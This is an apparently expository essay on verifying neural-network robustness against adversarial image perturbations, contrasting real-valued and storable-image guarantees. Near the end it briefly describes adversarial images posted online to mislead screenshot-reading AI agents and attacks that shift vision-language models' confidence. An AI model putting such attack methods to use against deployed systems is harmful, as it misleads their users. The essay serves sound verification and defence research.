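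An L2 attack can waste its budget in the same way. Take the linear classifier and the digit with 300 blocked pixels again, and let B be the L2 budget. An even change over all 784 pixels would lower the margin by 28B times the weight, since √784 = 28. If the attack clips that change and stops, the drop is 17.3B times the weight. If it spreads the whole budget over the 484 usable pixels instead, the drop is 22B times the weight, since √484 = 22. (This assumes that the budget is small enough for none of these pixels to reach black or white.)

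Croce and Hein built an L1 attack that uses the exact calculation and adapts both its step size and the number of channels it changes. They combined it with two other attacks and tested published CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images. They measured robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still labels correctly under attack. For three networks trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together, robust accuracy fell from the 53 to 55 per cent reported in the original papers to between 46.5 and 51.9 per cent. It fell much further for two networks with L∞ training, from 81.2 to 15.1 per cent (after retraining with the original code) and from 59.6 to 7.6 per cent.

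Only part of these drops comes from respecting the range. When Croce and Hein changed only the projection, the older attacks improved slightly, while their own adaptive attack improved more. They also trained a network on examples generated by the new attack, and it had a robust accuracy of about 60 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier network.

### Few-pixel attacks

Under an L0 budget, black and white are the only limits on a changed pixel's value. Without them, an attacker could make a single pixel a million times brighter than white, and few networks would still classify the image correctly.

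In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2026) verify robustness with a lower and an upper bound on every channel, which are 0 and 1 for colour images. They allow any input within these bounds that differs from the original in at most t pixels. A changed pixel may change in all its channels.

Most fast verifiers work with boxes. But any pixel could be one of the t that change, so the smallest box around the allowed inputs contains every possible image. No useful classifier gives all images the same label, so a proof over that box must fail.

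A tighter enclosure is the *convex hull*, the smallest set that contains the allowed inputs and every straight line between two of its points. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen prove that a point in the valid range belongs to the hull exactly when its pixel changes sum to at most t, with each change measured as a fraction of the distance to the limit in that direction. If a pixel has grey level 200, a change to 100 counts as 0.5 and a change to 255 counts as 1. In a colour pixel, only the channel with the largest fraction counts.

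To bound a linear function over this set, the verifier computes how much each pixel alone could lower it and adds up the t largest drops. For example, if t = 2 and a three-pixel greyscale image has values (p, q, r) = (55, 100, 205), the function 2p − q + 3r + 200 equals 825. Moving p to black (0) lowers it by 110, moving q to white (255) lowers it by 155, and moving r to black lowers it by 615.

| Set used for the bound | Largest possible drop | Lower bound |
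|---|---|---|
| At most two changed pixels, or their convex hull | 615 + 155 = 770 | 55 |
| All three pixels free within the valid range | 615 + 155 + 110 = 880 | −55 |
| Sum of fractions at most 2, without the range | 2 × 615 = 1,230 | −405 |

Only the first bound proves that the function stays positive. The third set drops the limit at black and white, so both units of its budget can go to r, which takes r far below black. For images with many pixels, this set has almost the same volume as the convex hull, but its sharp corners still make the bound much worse. In tests on three MNIST networks, even the plain box did better than this set when more than four pixels were changed.

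The worst case in the first row is (55, 255, 0), which can be stored as an 8-bit image. A linear function always has its minimum at an input whose changed pixels are black or white, so allowing fractional pixel values cannot worsen the bound for a single linear function. A whole network is not linear, so its worst case can still lie between grey levels.

The new bound is rarely enough by itself to prove robustness. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it with t = 1 on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks. It proved 94 of the 97 robust cases on one MNIST network, but none of the 94 on the largest MNIST network. It also proved none for CIFAR-10 or for Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

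The new bound is more useful inside CoVerD, a complete verifier for attacks that change at most t pixels. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion groups of five pixels, too many to check individually. CoVerD instead checks larger sets of up to 200 pixels, chosen so that every group of t pixels lies in at least one of them. If a check fails, CoVerD splits the set into smaller ones. The original version let all pixels in a set change at once. With the new bound, at most t of them change, so larger sets pass and CoVerD needs fewer checks.

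This made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast at proving robustness on its hardest benchmarks, with three to six changed pixels. The geometric mean speedup was 3.16. CoVerD was sometimes slower with this change, but only on cases that both versions finished within minutes. The proofs cover all real pixel values from black to white, which include the integer values in stored images.

### Gaussian smoothing beyond the range

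One widely used proof method does not clip at all. *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs a network on each copy and returns the most frequent label. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, this smoothed classifier keeps its label for every input within an L2 distance of

r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(E₀) − Φ⁻¹(E₁)).

Here E₀ and E₁ are the probabilities of the most frequent and second most frequent labels, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, E₀ = 0.9 and E₁ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64, or about 163 grey levels. In practice a program estimates these probabilities from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

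This certified ball includes inputs in which a black pixel has dropped to −163. The noise also makes a black pixel negative in half of the copies. The guarantee still holds, because the formula works for any real-valued input and so covers all valid images in the ball. However, the radius can be smaller than necessary. If the smoothed classifier changes its label at a point just outside the valid pixel range, the certified ball must stop short of that point, even though no image lies there.

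Discarding the part of the ball outside the range does not by itself increase the radius. Every channel can change by at least 127.5 grey levels in one direction, so in an image with many channels, part of the ball's surface, at distance r from the image, stays inside the range.

In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) use the limit to strengthen a certificate with a second ball. They search near the original image for another point whose certified ball is larger and contains the first. The part of the larger ball's edge nearest the original image may then lie outside the pixel range, where it does not matter because no image can have those values.

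Suppose the original is a two-pixel image (10, 100), and the search finds a ball of radius 60 around (40, 100). The point on its edge nearest to the original is (−20, 100), which gives a radius of 30. But that point is not a valid image, because its first pixel is below 0, the value for black. The nearest valid points on the edge have a first pixel of 0 and a second pixel of about 55 or 145. They are 45.8 grey levels from the original, so the radius for valid images rises from 30 to 45.8.

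The full method improved the radius for more than 80 per cent of images in Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, by about 5 per cent on average. The method also uses overlapping balls, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the range. In Cullen and colleagues' faster variant, the search increased the time per image from 0.12 to 1.13 seconds, and using the range added no measurable time.

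For L1, Voracek and Hein derived formulas that account for the pixel range and certify significantly more robustness with the same classifier and noise. An L1 change of more than 255 grey levels must involve at least two channels of a valid image, so a guarantee for images need not cover changes that large to a single channel. Levine and Feizi's method assumes a bounded range from the start, and its deterministic version works on 8-bit data.

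## The view that every real-valued input should be checked

Most verifiers treat a pixel value as a real number. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) surveyed 39 works on robustness verification in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*. Their general definition requires the label to stay the same for every input within a given distance of the original, without requiring pixel values to be whole numbers. On the 0-to-1 scale, Tjeng and colleagues define the set of valid inputs as [0, 1]ᵐ, where m is the number of channel values. Each channel value can be any real number in that range, so 120.3/255 is as valid as 120/255.

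The main argument for checking every real-valued input is that a proof over this larger set also covers every image file. A second, practical argument is that the fastest proof methods work on continuous sets. The one-pixel network, whose margin is ReLU(t − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − t) − 0.2 for t between 0 and 1, shows how these methods work and what they report when every stored image is safe but some other real-valued inputs are not.

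### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its centre μ and its radius r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns the centres into Wμ + b and the radii into |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the program applies the function to both ends of the interval. For the one-pixel network this gives:

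| Quantity | Interval |
|---|---|
| t | 0 to 1 |
| t − 0.5, and likewise 0.5 − t | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Output of each ReLU | 0 to 0.5 |
| Score of the correct class | 0 to 1 |
| Margin | −0.2 to 0.8 |

The lower bound on the margin is negative, so the verifier cannot prove robustness. Interval bounds do not provide a counterexample either, so it reports "unknown". The lower bound is exact here, but the upper bound is too high, since the margin never exceeds 0.3. The method treats the two ReLU outputs as independent, although at least one of them is always zero.

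Restricting the pixel to whole numbers would not change the table. Although t could then only be 0 or 1, its interval would still run from 0 to 1, and every later row follows from that interval.

Computing interval bounds takes about as much computation as running the network twice. The bounds are often loose for ordinary networks, so Gowal and colleagues trained networks to keep the intervals narrow. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, this cut the share of test images without a proof from the previous best of 78.22 per cent to 67.96 per cent.

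### Linear relaxation

Tighter bounds need to account for how the numbers in a network depend on each other. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy network that closely resembles the one-pixel example. It has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, whose sum is s. One ReLU receives s and the other receives −s. The task is to prove that their outputs add up to less than 5, or, written as a margin, that 5 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) > 0.

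Interval bounds fail on this task. Since s lies between −4 and 4, each ReLU output lies between 0 and 4, and the lower bound on the margin is 5 − 4 − 4 = −3.

A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with linear bounds. If a ReLU's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). These bounds form a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. In the toy network, the upper bounds are (s + 4)/2 and (4 − s)/2. They add up to 4 for every s, so the margin is at least 1, which proves the property.

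A linear programming solver can find the best bound that the triangles allow, but it is slow on large networks. CROWN (*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, 2018) is much faster. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, explain that CROWN uses a single lower line, y ≥ αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. Starting from the output, CROWN substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the margin. It then minimises that function over the allowed inputs.

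Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. In the one-pixel network, slopes of 1 and 0 give the bound t − 0.7, which falls to −0.7 at t = 0. With equal slopes, t cancels and the bound is −0.2. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent. No slopes can give a bound above −0.2 for this network, because that is the true minimum over real-valued inputs.

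Relaxations can be very loose on larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues compared several of them with exact results on small MNIST networks, and for L∞ the best proved distance was less than half the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. A network that is robust up to 0.1, or 25.5 grey levels, would then be proved robust only up to about 0.05. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds obtainable by relaxing each layer separately (*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*). The smallest distances at which attacks succeeded were still 1.5 to 5 times the distances proved safe. Loose relaxations, rather than fractional pixel values, therefore explain many of the missing proofs.

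### Branch and bound

A relaxation loses precision only at *unstable* ReLUs, whose input may be negative or positive. Branch and bound splits the problem at one of them into two parts. In one part, the input is at least zero and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. In the other, the input is negative and the ReLU outputs zero. The verifier computes a new lower bound on the margin for each part, discards the parts whose bound is positive, and splits the others again. If it finds an input with a negative margin, it stops and returns that input as a counterexample.

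Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear on each remaining part, so the method is complete for real-valued inputs. But *Learning to Split* (2025) points out that a network with N ReLUs has up to 2ᴺ combinations of states. The method therefore depends on discarding most parts early.

Splitting the one-pixel network at t = 0.5 gives a margin of 0.3 − t below that value and t − 0.7 above it. The verifier evaluates the network at t = 0.5, gets −0.2 and reports a real-valued counterexample, which further splitting would not remove.

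A verifier could also split the range of each pixel. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls this inefficient for inputs with many dimensions and splits only ReLUs. Halving the range of every channel of every pixel in a CIFAR-10 image once would create 2³⁰⁷² parts.

Fast bound propagation could not at first use the splits. Suppose the verifier has fixed the ReLUs of the one-pixel network so that t ≥ 0.5 and the margin is t − 0.7. If the program minimises over the whole range from 0 to 1, it gets −0.7 at t = 0, where the constraint t ≥ 0.5 does not hold. The β-CROWN method of Wang and colleagues subtracts β(t − 0.5) from the margin, for some β ≥ 0. The subtracted term is never negative where t ≥ 0.5, so the result is still a valid lower bound there. With β = 1, t cancels and the bound rises to −0.2. Branch and bound with this method was up to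 a thousand times as fast as earlier versions that used linear programming.

### The integer variables in MIPVerify

MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, hands its linear constraints and binary variables to a solver for mixed-integer programs. The name can suggest that the pixels are whole numbers, but the integer variables describe ReLUs. For an unstable ReLU with input z between l and u and output y, the program contains a variable a and these constraints:

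- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z
- y ≤ u·a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- a is 0 or 1

If a = 0, the second line forces y to be 0. If a = 1, the third line gives y ≤ z, and since y ≥ z as well, y = z. So a records whether the ReLU is off or on. Letting a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the constraints back into the triangle relaxation. For layers that take a maximum, additional 0-or-1 variables record which input is the largest.

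The program for the one-pixel network has two such variables, one per ReLU, and a pixel t that may take any real value from 0 to 1. The solver looks for a misclassified input and can return any t between 0.3 and 0.7. (Adding integer variables for the pixels is possible, but it changes the problem that the solver has to handle.)

The method is practical when few ReLUs are unstable. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs and a budget of 0.1, only about 121 were unstable for an average image. Tjeng and colleagues found that 4.38 per cent of the test images were misclassified by this network or had a real-valued counterexample, and they proved the network robust on all the others.

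### The leading tools in 2026

The best tools still combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition also includes tasks without images, such as aircraft collision avoidance.

| Tool | Score in the regular track | Main methods |
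|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | Linear bounds with tuned slopes, branch and bound, a mixed-integer program for smaller networks |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | Several kinds of bounds, mixed-integer programming, branch and bound |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | Zonotopes (a type of linear relaxation), branch and bound on inputs or ReLUs |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | Logical search over ReLU states, combined with relaxations |

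SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives a rough idea of how much splitting helps. It runs an attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, but it also took part in fewer benchmarks.

No tool is described as restricting pixels to whole grey levels. The closest is SobolBox, which can search over rounded samples when a benchmark has binary inputs, but it never reports a proof in that mode.

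### What one proof covers

A continuous guarantee does not depend on the number of bits per channel. In a 16-bit PNG, white is 65,535, which is 257 × 255, so there are 256 more values between any two neighbouring 8-bit grey levels. One of them corresponds to t = 128/257, or about 0.498, where the one-pixel network has a margin of −0.198. A discrete guarantee for 8-bit files would therefore fail for 16-bit files with the same budget, unless the software reduces them to 8 bits first.

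Resizing can also produce values between the grey levels. A program that halves a picture's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels turns the values 100, 101, 101 and 101 into 100.75. If it keeps the fraction, the network receives a value that an 8-bit pixel cannot store. A guarantee that covers only integer pixel values in the smaller picture does not cover this input.

A continuous guarantee covers the fractional pixel values that resizing can produce, and for L∞ budgets it also extends to the original file. If no pixel of the full-size picture changes by more than k grey levels, no average of those pixels changes by more than k either. A proof for every real-valued input within k of the resized picture therefore covers every file within k of the full-size one. This holds for any resizing method whose weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Bicubic resizing has some negative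 weights, so a change can grow beyond k and the proof must cover a larger budget.

Verifiers already include impossible cases when they approximate a network's activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a relaxation may include activations that no input can produce, but must never leave out one that can occur. Including fractional pixel values is harmless to a proof for the same reason, but it matters when the proof fails. Branch and bound can eventually remove the impossible activations but not the fractional inputs, so the verifier may return a counterexample that no 8-bit file can store.

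### Convex sets and whole-number pixels

Many of the tools for attacks and proofs assume that inputs can vary continuously. A gradient measures the effect of an arbitrarily small change, but the smallest change to a stored image is one grey level. Linear programming needs a convex set, but stored images are isolated points, so a verifier that uses it has to replace them with their convex hull. For an L∞ box with ends at whole grey levels, the hull is the entire box, so the verifier still checks every real-valued input in it.

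Restricting pixels to whole numbers does not tighten the bounds computed over such a box either. Tjeng and colleagues note that interval arithmetic is already optimal for the first layer's output, because the pixels can vary independently. The highest and lowest outputs occur at corners of the box, which are stored images. Interval bounds in later layers depend only on the ends of the previous intervals, so they also stay the same. CROWN's last step minimises a linear function of the pixels, whose minimum also lies at a corner. A verifier could benefit from whole numbers only by using them elsewhere, for example when it relaxes the ReLUs.

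The argument is weaker for other budgets, because rounding down a fractional L∞ budget tightens the bounds, and under an L2 budget the convex hull of the stored images can be much smaller than the ball of real-valued inputs.

### An early remark on rounding

Carlini and Wagner gave an early reason for ignoring the difference between integer and real-valued pixels. In 2016 they wrote that rounding an attack's output to whole grey levels "will slightly degrade the quality" of the adversarial example. When they needed to restore an attack after rounding, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again, and this search never failed.

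The remark supports working with real numbers first, but not the claim that rounding is always harmless. In the same passage, they explain that rounding rarely affects the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 0.1, but that their own attacks make much smaller changes, for which the effects "cannot be ignored". They also had a way to check and repair each result, whereas a verifier that stops at a fractional counterexample does neither.

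### Networks that fail only between grey levels

The main objection to this view is that a proof over real-valued inputs may fail even when every stored image is safe. Supporters can reply that such a network should fail the check. Its label is correct at every grey level but wrong somewhere between them, so its scores must change sharply over less than one level. Changing the file format or resizing the image could then cause a wrong label.

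The first part of the reply is right for L∞ budgets of whole grey levels, because the margin must fall below zero within half a grey level of a safe stored image.

But in a large image, the classifier's output can change a lot without a steep slope in any single channel, because small effects in many channels add up. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, a change of at most one grey level. This shows that labels can change over such a short distance. The altered images still had integer pixel values, though, so the result is not an example of a network that fails only between grey levels.

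It is easy to build a network that treats fractional inputs differently from integers. The SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 turns logic puzzles into networks whose inputs should be 0 or 1. Because verifiers also allow values in between, each network has a second output that becomes positive for fractional inputs, which the query uses to exclude them. This check takes only two hidden units per input. There is no sign that ordinary training produces anything so exact, but a verifier cannot rule it out in advance.

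For other budgets, the reply can fail completely. A linear classifier has no sharp behaviour, yet at a budget of 2.5 grey levels it can classify every integer-valued image within the budget correctly and still misclassify a real-valued one. Rounding the budget down to a whole number removes the problem, but there is no such simple correction in L2.

Published results limit how much the objection can matter for a given network. The share of images with a discrete guarantee is at least the share with a continuous proof. It is at most the ordinary accuracy, because the unchanged image is one of the stored images the network must classify correctly. The table gives both limits for two networks from Tjeng and colleagues and two that Ladner and colleagues report.

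| Network and L∞ budget | Continuous proof | Ordinary accuracy | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 (Tjeng and colleagues) | 95.62% | 98.11% | 2.49 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (Tjeng and colleagues) | 49.80% | 60.86% | 11.06 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 (Ladner and colleagues) | 66.04% | 83.54% | 17.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Ladner and colleagues) | 35.49% | 57.19% | 21.70 |

On the MNIST network, even a perfect check of stored images could add proofs for at most 2.49 per cent of the test set. The possible gain is larger on the CIFAR-10 networks. In the third row, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 6.58 per cent of the images and found a real-valued counterexample for about another 10.9 per cent, all of which the network labels correctly. The discrete guarantee may still hold for some of that 10.9 per cent, depending on how many of the counterexamples are still misclassified after rounding.

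## The view that only storable images count

When a verifier finds a counterexample with fractional grey levels, the network does mislabel that array of numbers. Bu et al. and Bonnet et al. reply that nobody deploys the network alone. A deployed classifier receives a file, decodes it, normalises the grey levels and only then runs the network. An attacker who wants a wrong label has to supply a file, so they can't use an array that no file can store.

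### The network and the classifier

Bu and colleagues distinguish *real* adversarial examples, which fool the network g, from *integer* ones, which fool the whole classifier f. They object that almost all published attacks target g, although people use f.

The distinction also affects what an attacker needs to know. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the resulting class probabilities. Normalisation happens inside the classifier and varies from one classifier to another, so the attacker cannot tell which numbers the network receives. Bu and colleagues count the black-box attacks ZOO, AutoZOOM and GenAttack as "gray-box" because these attacks call the target's normalisation directly.

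Bonnet and colleagues apply the argument to *white-box* attacks, in which the attacker knows every detail of the classifier. Such an attacker can build a private copy and feed it any numbers, but the aim is to fool the original, and knowing how the original works doesn't give access to its memory. Someone who has the source code of a social network's image tagger still has to post a picture in a format that the site can read.

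In a survey of 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two computer vision conferences in 2019, 22 (88 per cent) produced arrays of real numbers. The example pictures in these papers had to be rounded for publication, so it is uncertain whether the printed versions would fool a classifier.

Supporters of this view also point out that the simplest defence against most of these attacks would be to check whether the input consists of whole grey levels. For inputs on the 0-to-1 scale, a program could multiply each value by 255 and reject the array if any result is not close to an integer. This would stop nearly every fractional array, but it would not stop an attacker who uploads an image file. An evaluation that uses fractional arrays could therefore give an excellent score to a useless defence.

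### From a remark on precision to a threat model

Bu and colleagues trace the problem to a 2014 remark by Goodfellow and colleagues that it is not rational for a classifier to react to changes smaller than an 8-bit image can record. This is a requirement on fractional inputs, and the one-pixel network from the earlier sections violates it even though it labels every stored image correctly. The remark therefore also supports checking every real-valued input.

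Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, assume integer pixel values from 0 to 255. Their basic iterative method changes each value by one grey level per step. With a budget of 8, it takes 10 steps and clips the result to the budget after each one. Every intermediate result is a storable image, so the final one needs no rounding. Bu and colleagues later examined 35 attack and verification methods and found that only this one defines its search over integers.

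In the same year, Carlini and Wagner stated the requirement as a constraint but left it out of their own formulation, and noted that earlier work had largely ignored it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) based a defence on the mismatch between a network, which assumes continuous input, and an 8-bit colour pixel, which has about 16 million possible colours. The paper's hypothesis is that even this is more detail than a classifier needs, so storing fewer bits would leave an attacker fewer options without harming accuracy.

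Some later attacks made rounding part of the search. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) suggests rounding at each iteration "to ensure the attack is a valid image". Bonnet and colleagues call this attack (DDN) a rare example of a powerful attack that produces whole-number pixels by itself. *Walking on the Edge* reports that rounding after every iteration works better than rounding once at the end, because later iterations can compensate for the effects of rounding.

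These papers treat rounding as something that affects whether an attack works. Bu and colleagues (2019) and Bonnet and colleagues (2020) went further and made storability part of the definition of an attack on a classifier.

### Uploads, cameras and direct calls

The argument is strongest for uploaded images. The attacker can set every pixel in a PNG file, but only to one of 256 grey levels, and the service does all the processing after that.

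An attacker has less control over pixel values when the image passes through a camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and fed the automatically cropped photographs to an ImageNet classifier, which still mislabelled a large fraction of them. The classifier's input was again a digital image, but its pixel values depended on the lighting, the angle and the sensor as well as on the attacker, so a carefully chosen change of a third of a grey level would be of no use. According to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), a physical change must be large enough for the camera to perceive and must use colours that a printer can reproduce.

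Bu and colleagues say that their rounding problem does not affect printed or displayed attacks. They still think stored images are worth studying, partly because an attacker who cannot fool a classifier digitally will also struggle to do so physically. However, a discrete guarantee covers a photograph only if it differs from the checked image by no more than the perturbation budget, and a new camera angle can change many pixels by far more than 8 grey levels.

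The third possibility is an array in memory. A program that calls the network directly can pass it any floating-point numbers, and this need not involve an attacker. A simulator may render its scenes as fractional values and never save them. For such software, the reasoning behind this view leads to a different answer, because the inputs that can actually arrive include fractions. (They are still finite in number. The common 32-bit format, float32, has about 1.07 billion values from 0 to 1, compared with 256 grey levels.)

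### The float32 definition from NIPS 2017

Bonnet and colleagues direct much of their criticism at *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), a report on a contest at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. The report defines a digital attack as one in which the adversary can "choose specific float32 values as input for the model". According to the report, this might happen when an attacker uploads a PNG file designed to be read incorrectly.

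Bonnet and colleagues reply that an attack with a PNG file of this kind targets the image loader, the software that decodes the file, and not the classifier. Programmers already have rules for preventing such attacks, as they do for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Bonnet and colleagues also argue that an attacker who could inject any floating-point number would have no reason to keep pixel values between black and white.

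The first reply is convincing for uploads. A fault in the loader is a security problem that retraining the classifier would not fix. The report's example of spam evading a social media filter does not require such a fault, since an ordinary stored image could also evade the filter.

The second reply identifies an inconsistency but does not show how to resolve it. If pixel values must lie between black and white because the input is an image, then they should also be whole numbers for the same reason. But a program may clip its input to the range from 0 to 1 without rounding it, and for that program the usual real-valued set is exactly right.

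Bonnet and colleagues treat the float32 sentence as the competition's threat model, but the sentence comes from a general list of attack types, not from the contest rules. Entrants' programs had to save their adversarial images as PNG files, with budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 grey levels. The report also warns that rounding to 8 bits can sometimes defeat L-BFGS, one of the earliest attacks, because L-BFGS looks for the smallest change that works.

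### Resizing after decoding

Many classifiers resize and crop a picture after reading the file. Cropping only discards pixels, so the remaining values are still whole numbers, but resizing can produce fractions. Bonnet and colleagues answer that resizing happens inside the classifier, where the attacker cannot intervene, so the image to consider is the one before any preprocessing.

Suppose a classifier shrinks a 448 by 448 colour picture to 224 by 224 by averaging blocks of four pixels, without rounding the results. An average of four integers is a multiple of 0.25, so the network can receive 1,021 different values per channel instead of 256. If every pixel in the file may change by one grey level, each average can change by any of the nine multiples of 0.25 from −1 to 1. A check of the small picture that allows only whole-number changes would cover three of these and could miss a file that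 fools the classifier.

A discrete check therefore has to start from the file. The set of possible files is still finite, but in this example the check must vary 602,112 channel values instead of 150,528.

Some software rounds pixel values again after resizing. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots, models resizing as a step from one 8-bit image to another. This puts the network's inputs back on the grid of grey levels, but a check has to include the extra rounding. Two classifiers with the same network can therefore need different checks if only one of them rounds after resizing.

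### JPEG files and higher bit depths

JPEG restricts the possible images further. An encoder splits the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, converts each block into 64 frequency coefficients, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result. The first coefficient is eight times the difference between the block's average brightness and 128, the middle of the range. With a step size of 16, a typical value at medium quality, the average can only change in steps of two grey levels. A greyscale JPEG with this setting can store a uniform block at grey level 120 or 122, but not 121.

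Taken strictly, the argument for storable images also excludes some 8-bit counterexamples. If a service converts every upload to JPEG before classifying it, a PNG that fools the classifier directly is harmless unless the converted picture also fools it. Bu and colleagues and Bonnet and colleagues still count every array of integers from 0 to 255 as an image. This is the safe choice for a proof, because it covers every decoded JPEG within the budget. But a search over this set can return a counterexample that never reaches the network, which is their objection to searches over real numbers.

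Medical scanners and raw camera files commonly use 10 to 16 bits per channel, so their steps are finer than those of 8-bit images. The table shows the size of one step in 8-bit grey levels and the number of steps that fit into a budget of 8/255.

| Bits per channel | Possible values | One step in 8-bit grey levels | Whole steps within 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 1 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.249 | 32 |
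| 12 | 4,096 | 0.062 | 128 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.004 | 2,056 |

The two views differ less in practice as the steps between pixel values get smaller. In the earlier example, rounding to 8 bits could move the margin by up to 0.1, but rounding to 12 bits could move it by only about 0.006. A counterexample that can be stored in 12 bits may not be storable in 8, so a claim about "all storable images" is incomplete without the format.

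### Distances between files

If only images that can be stored as files count, the relevant distance is between two files. Bu and colleagues redefine the usual norms for pairs of integer images. Bonnet and colleagues likewise measure L2 distance before preprocessing, on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas many papers measure it after preprocessing.

Rounding can push an image out of an L2 budget, as shown earlier, but it can also bring the image closer to the original. Suppose an attack changes 100 channel values by 3 grey levels each and another 10,000 by 0.4. The real-valued L2 distance is √(900 + 1,600) = 50 grey levels. Rounding removes the small changes, so the saved image is 30 grey levels from the original.

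*Efficient Project Gradient Descent for Ensemble Adversarial Attack* (2019), which describes an entry to a contest that required integer pixels, reports that the choice of rounding rule affected both the success rate and the distance. For example, if a pixel's original value is 120 and an attack changes it to 119.6 or 120.4, rounding to the nearest integer restores 120 in both cases. Rounding down gives 119 and 120, so only the darkening remains.

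When images are resized, the L∞ distance also depends on whether it is measured before or after resizing. For example, if resizing averages each block of four pixels, an attacker can raise two of them by one grey level and lower the other two by one without changing the average. The distance is then 1 between the files and 0 between the resized images. Setting the budget in whole grey levels of the submitted file avoids this ambiguity. The rules in *CAAD 2018* (2018), a report on a later attack contest, come close to this by stating the budget as an integer L∞ difference from 4 to 16, before normalisation.

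### Attacks on vision-language models

Some recent attacks on vision-language models, which take a picture and text and answer in text, explicitly require their results to be valid 8-bit images. The attack by Aichberger and colleagues on AI agents clearly shows why. The attacker posts a picture on a social network and waits until someone's agent captures it in a screenshot, so the attacker cannot pass fractional pixel values to the model. Aichberger and colleagues allow only whole-number changes and round after every optimisation step.

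*Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (2025) instead adds, during optimisation, random noise about as large as the expected rounding error, so that the attack is more likely to still work after the image is saved and reloaded. These few papers are not enough to show how common such precautions have become since Bonnet and colleagues made their count.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, checked how storage affected their results. Their attack changes how confident a model appears to be in its answer without changing the answer. They ran it on four models with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and stored each result as an 8-bit image. All 120,000 stored images were within the budget and the valid range, but 7,370 were identical to the originals. In 328 of these cases, the attack had found no usable change.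 In the other 7,042, or 5.9 per cent of all results, rounding erased the change it had found.

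## The view that the executed arithmetic must be checked too

The two views so far disagree about which inputs to check, but both treat the network as an exact mathematical function. In practice, the computer that runs the network rounds at almost every step. Let m(r) again be the exact margin on an input r, and let m̂(r) be the margin between the scores the computer produces. The continuous and discrete guarantees defined earlier are both about m, but the label a user sees depends on m̂.

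A guarantee proved for continuous inputs also covers stored images, which are a subset of those inputs, so at worst it is more cautious than necessary. But rounding inside the network replaces the exact margin m with the computed margin m̂, which can be negative where m is positive, so the guarantee can be false for the program in use.

### A proved network that fails on a stored image

Float32, the usual format for running networks, keeps 24 binary digits. It can hold every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that it can hold only even numbers. Suppose a one-pixel network reads a grey level t, adds 16,777,216 in one layer and subtracts it again in the next. The result is the score of the correct class, and the other class always scores 0.5. The exact margin is t − 0.5. If the original pixel is 2 and the budget is one grey level, there are three stored images to check:

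| Grey level t | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Margin computed in float32 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The exact margin is at least 0.5 for every real t from 1 to 3, so the continuous guarantee holds. But float32 cannot represent 16,777,217 and rounds it to 16,777,216. A pixel with grey level 1 then scores 0, and the computer picks the wrong class. In float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, the same network labels all three images correctly.

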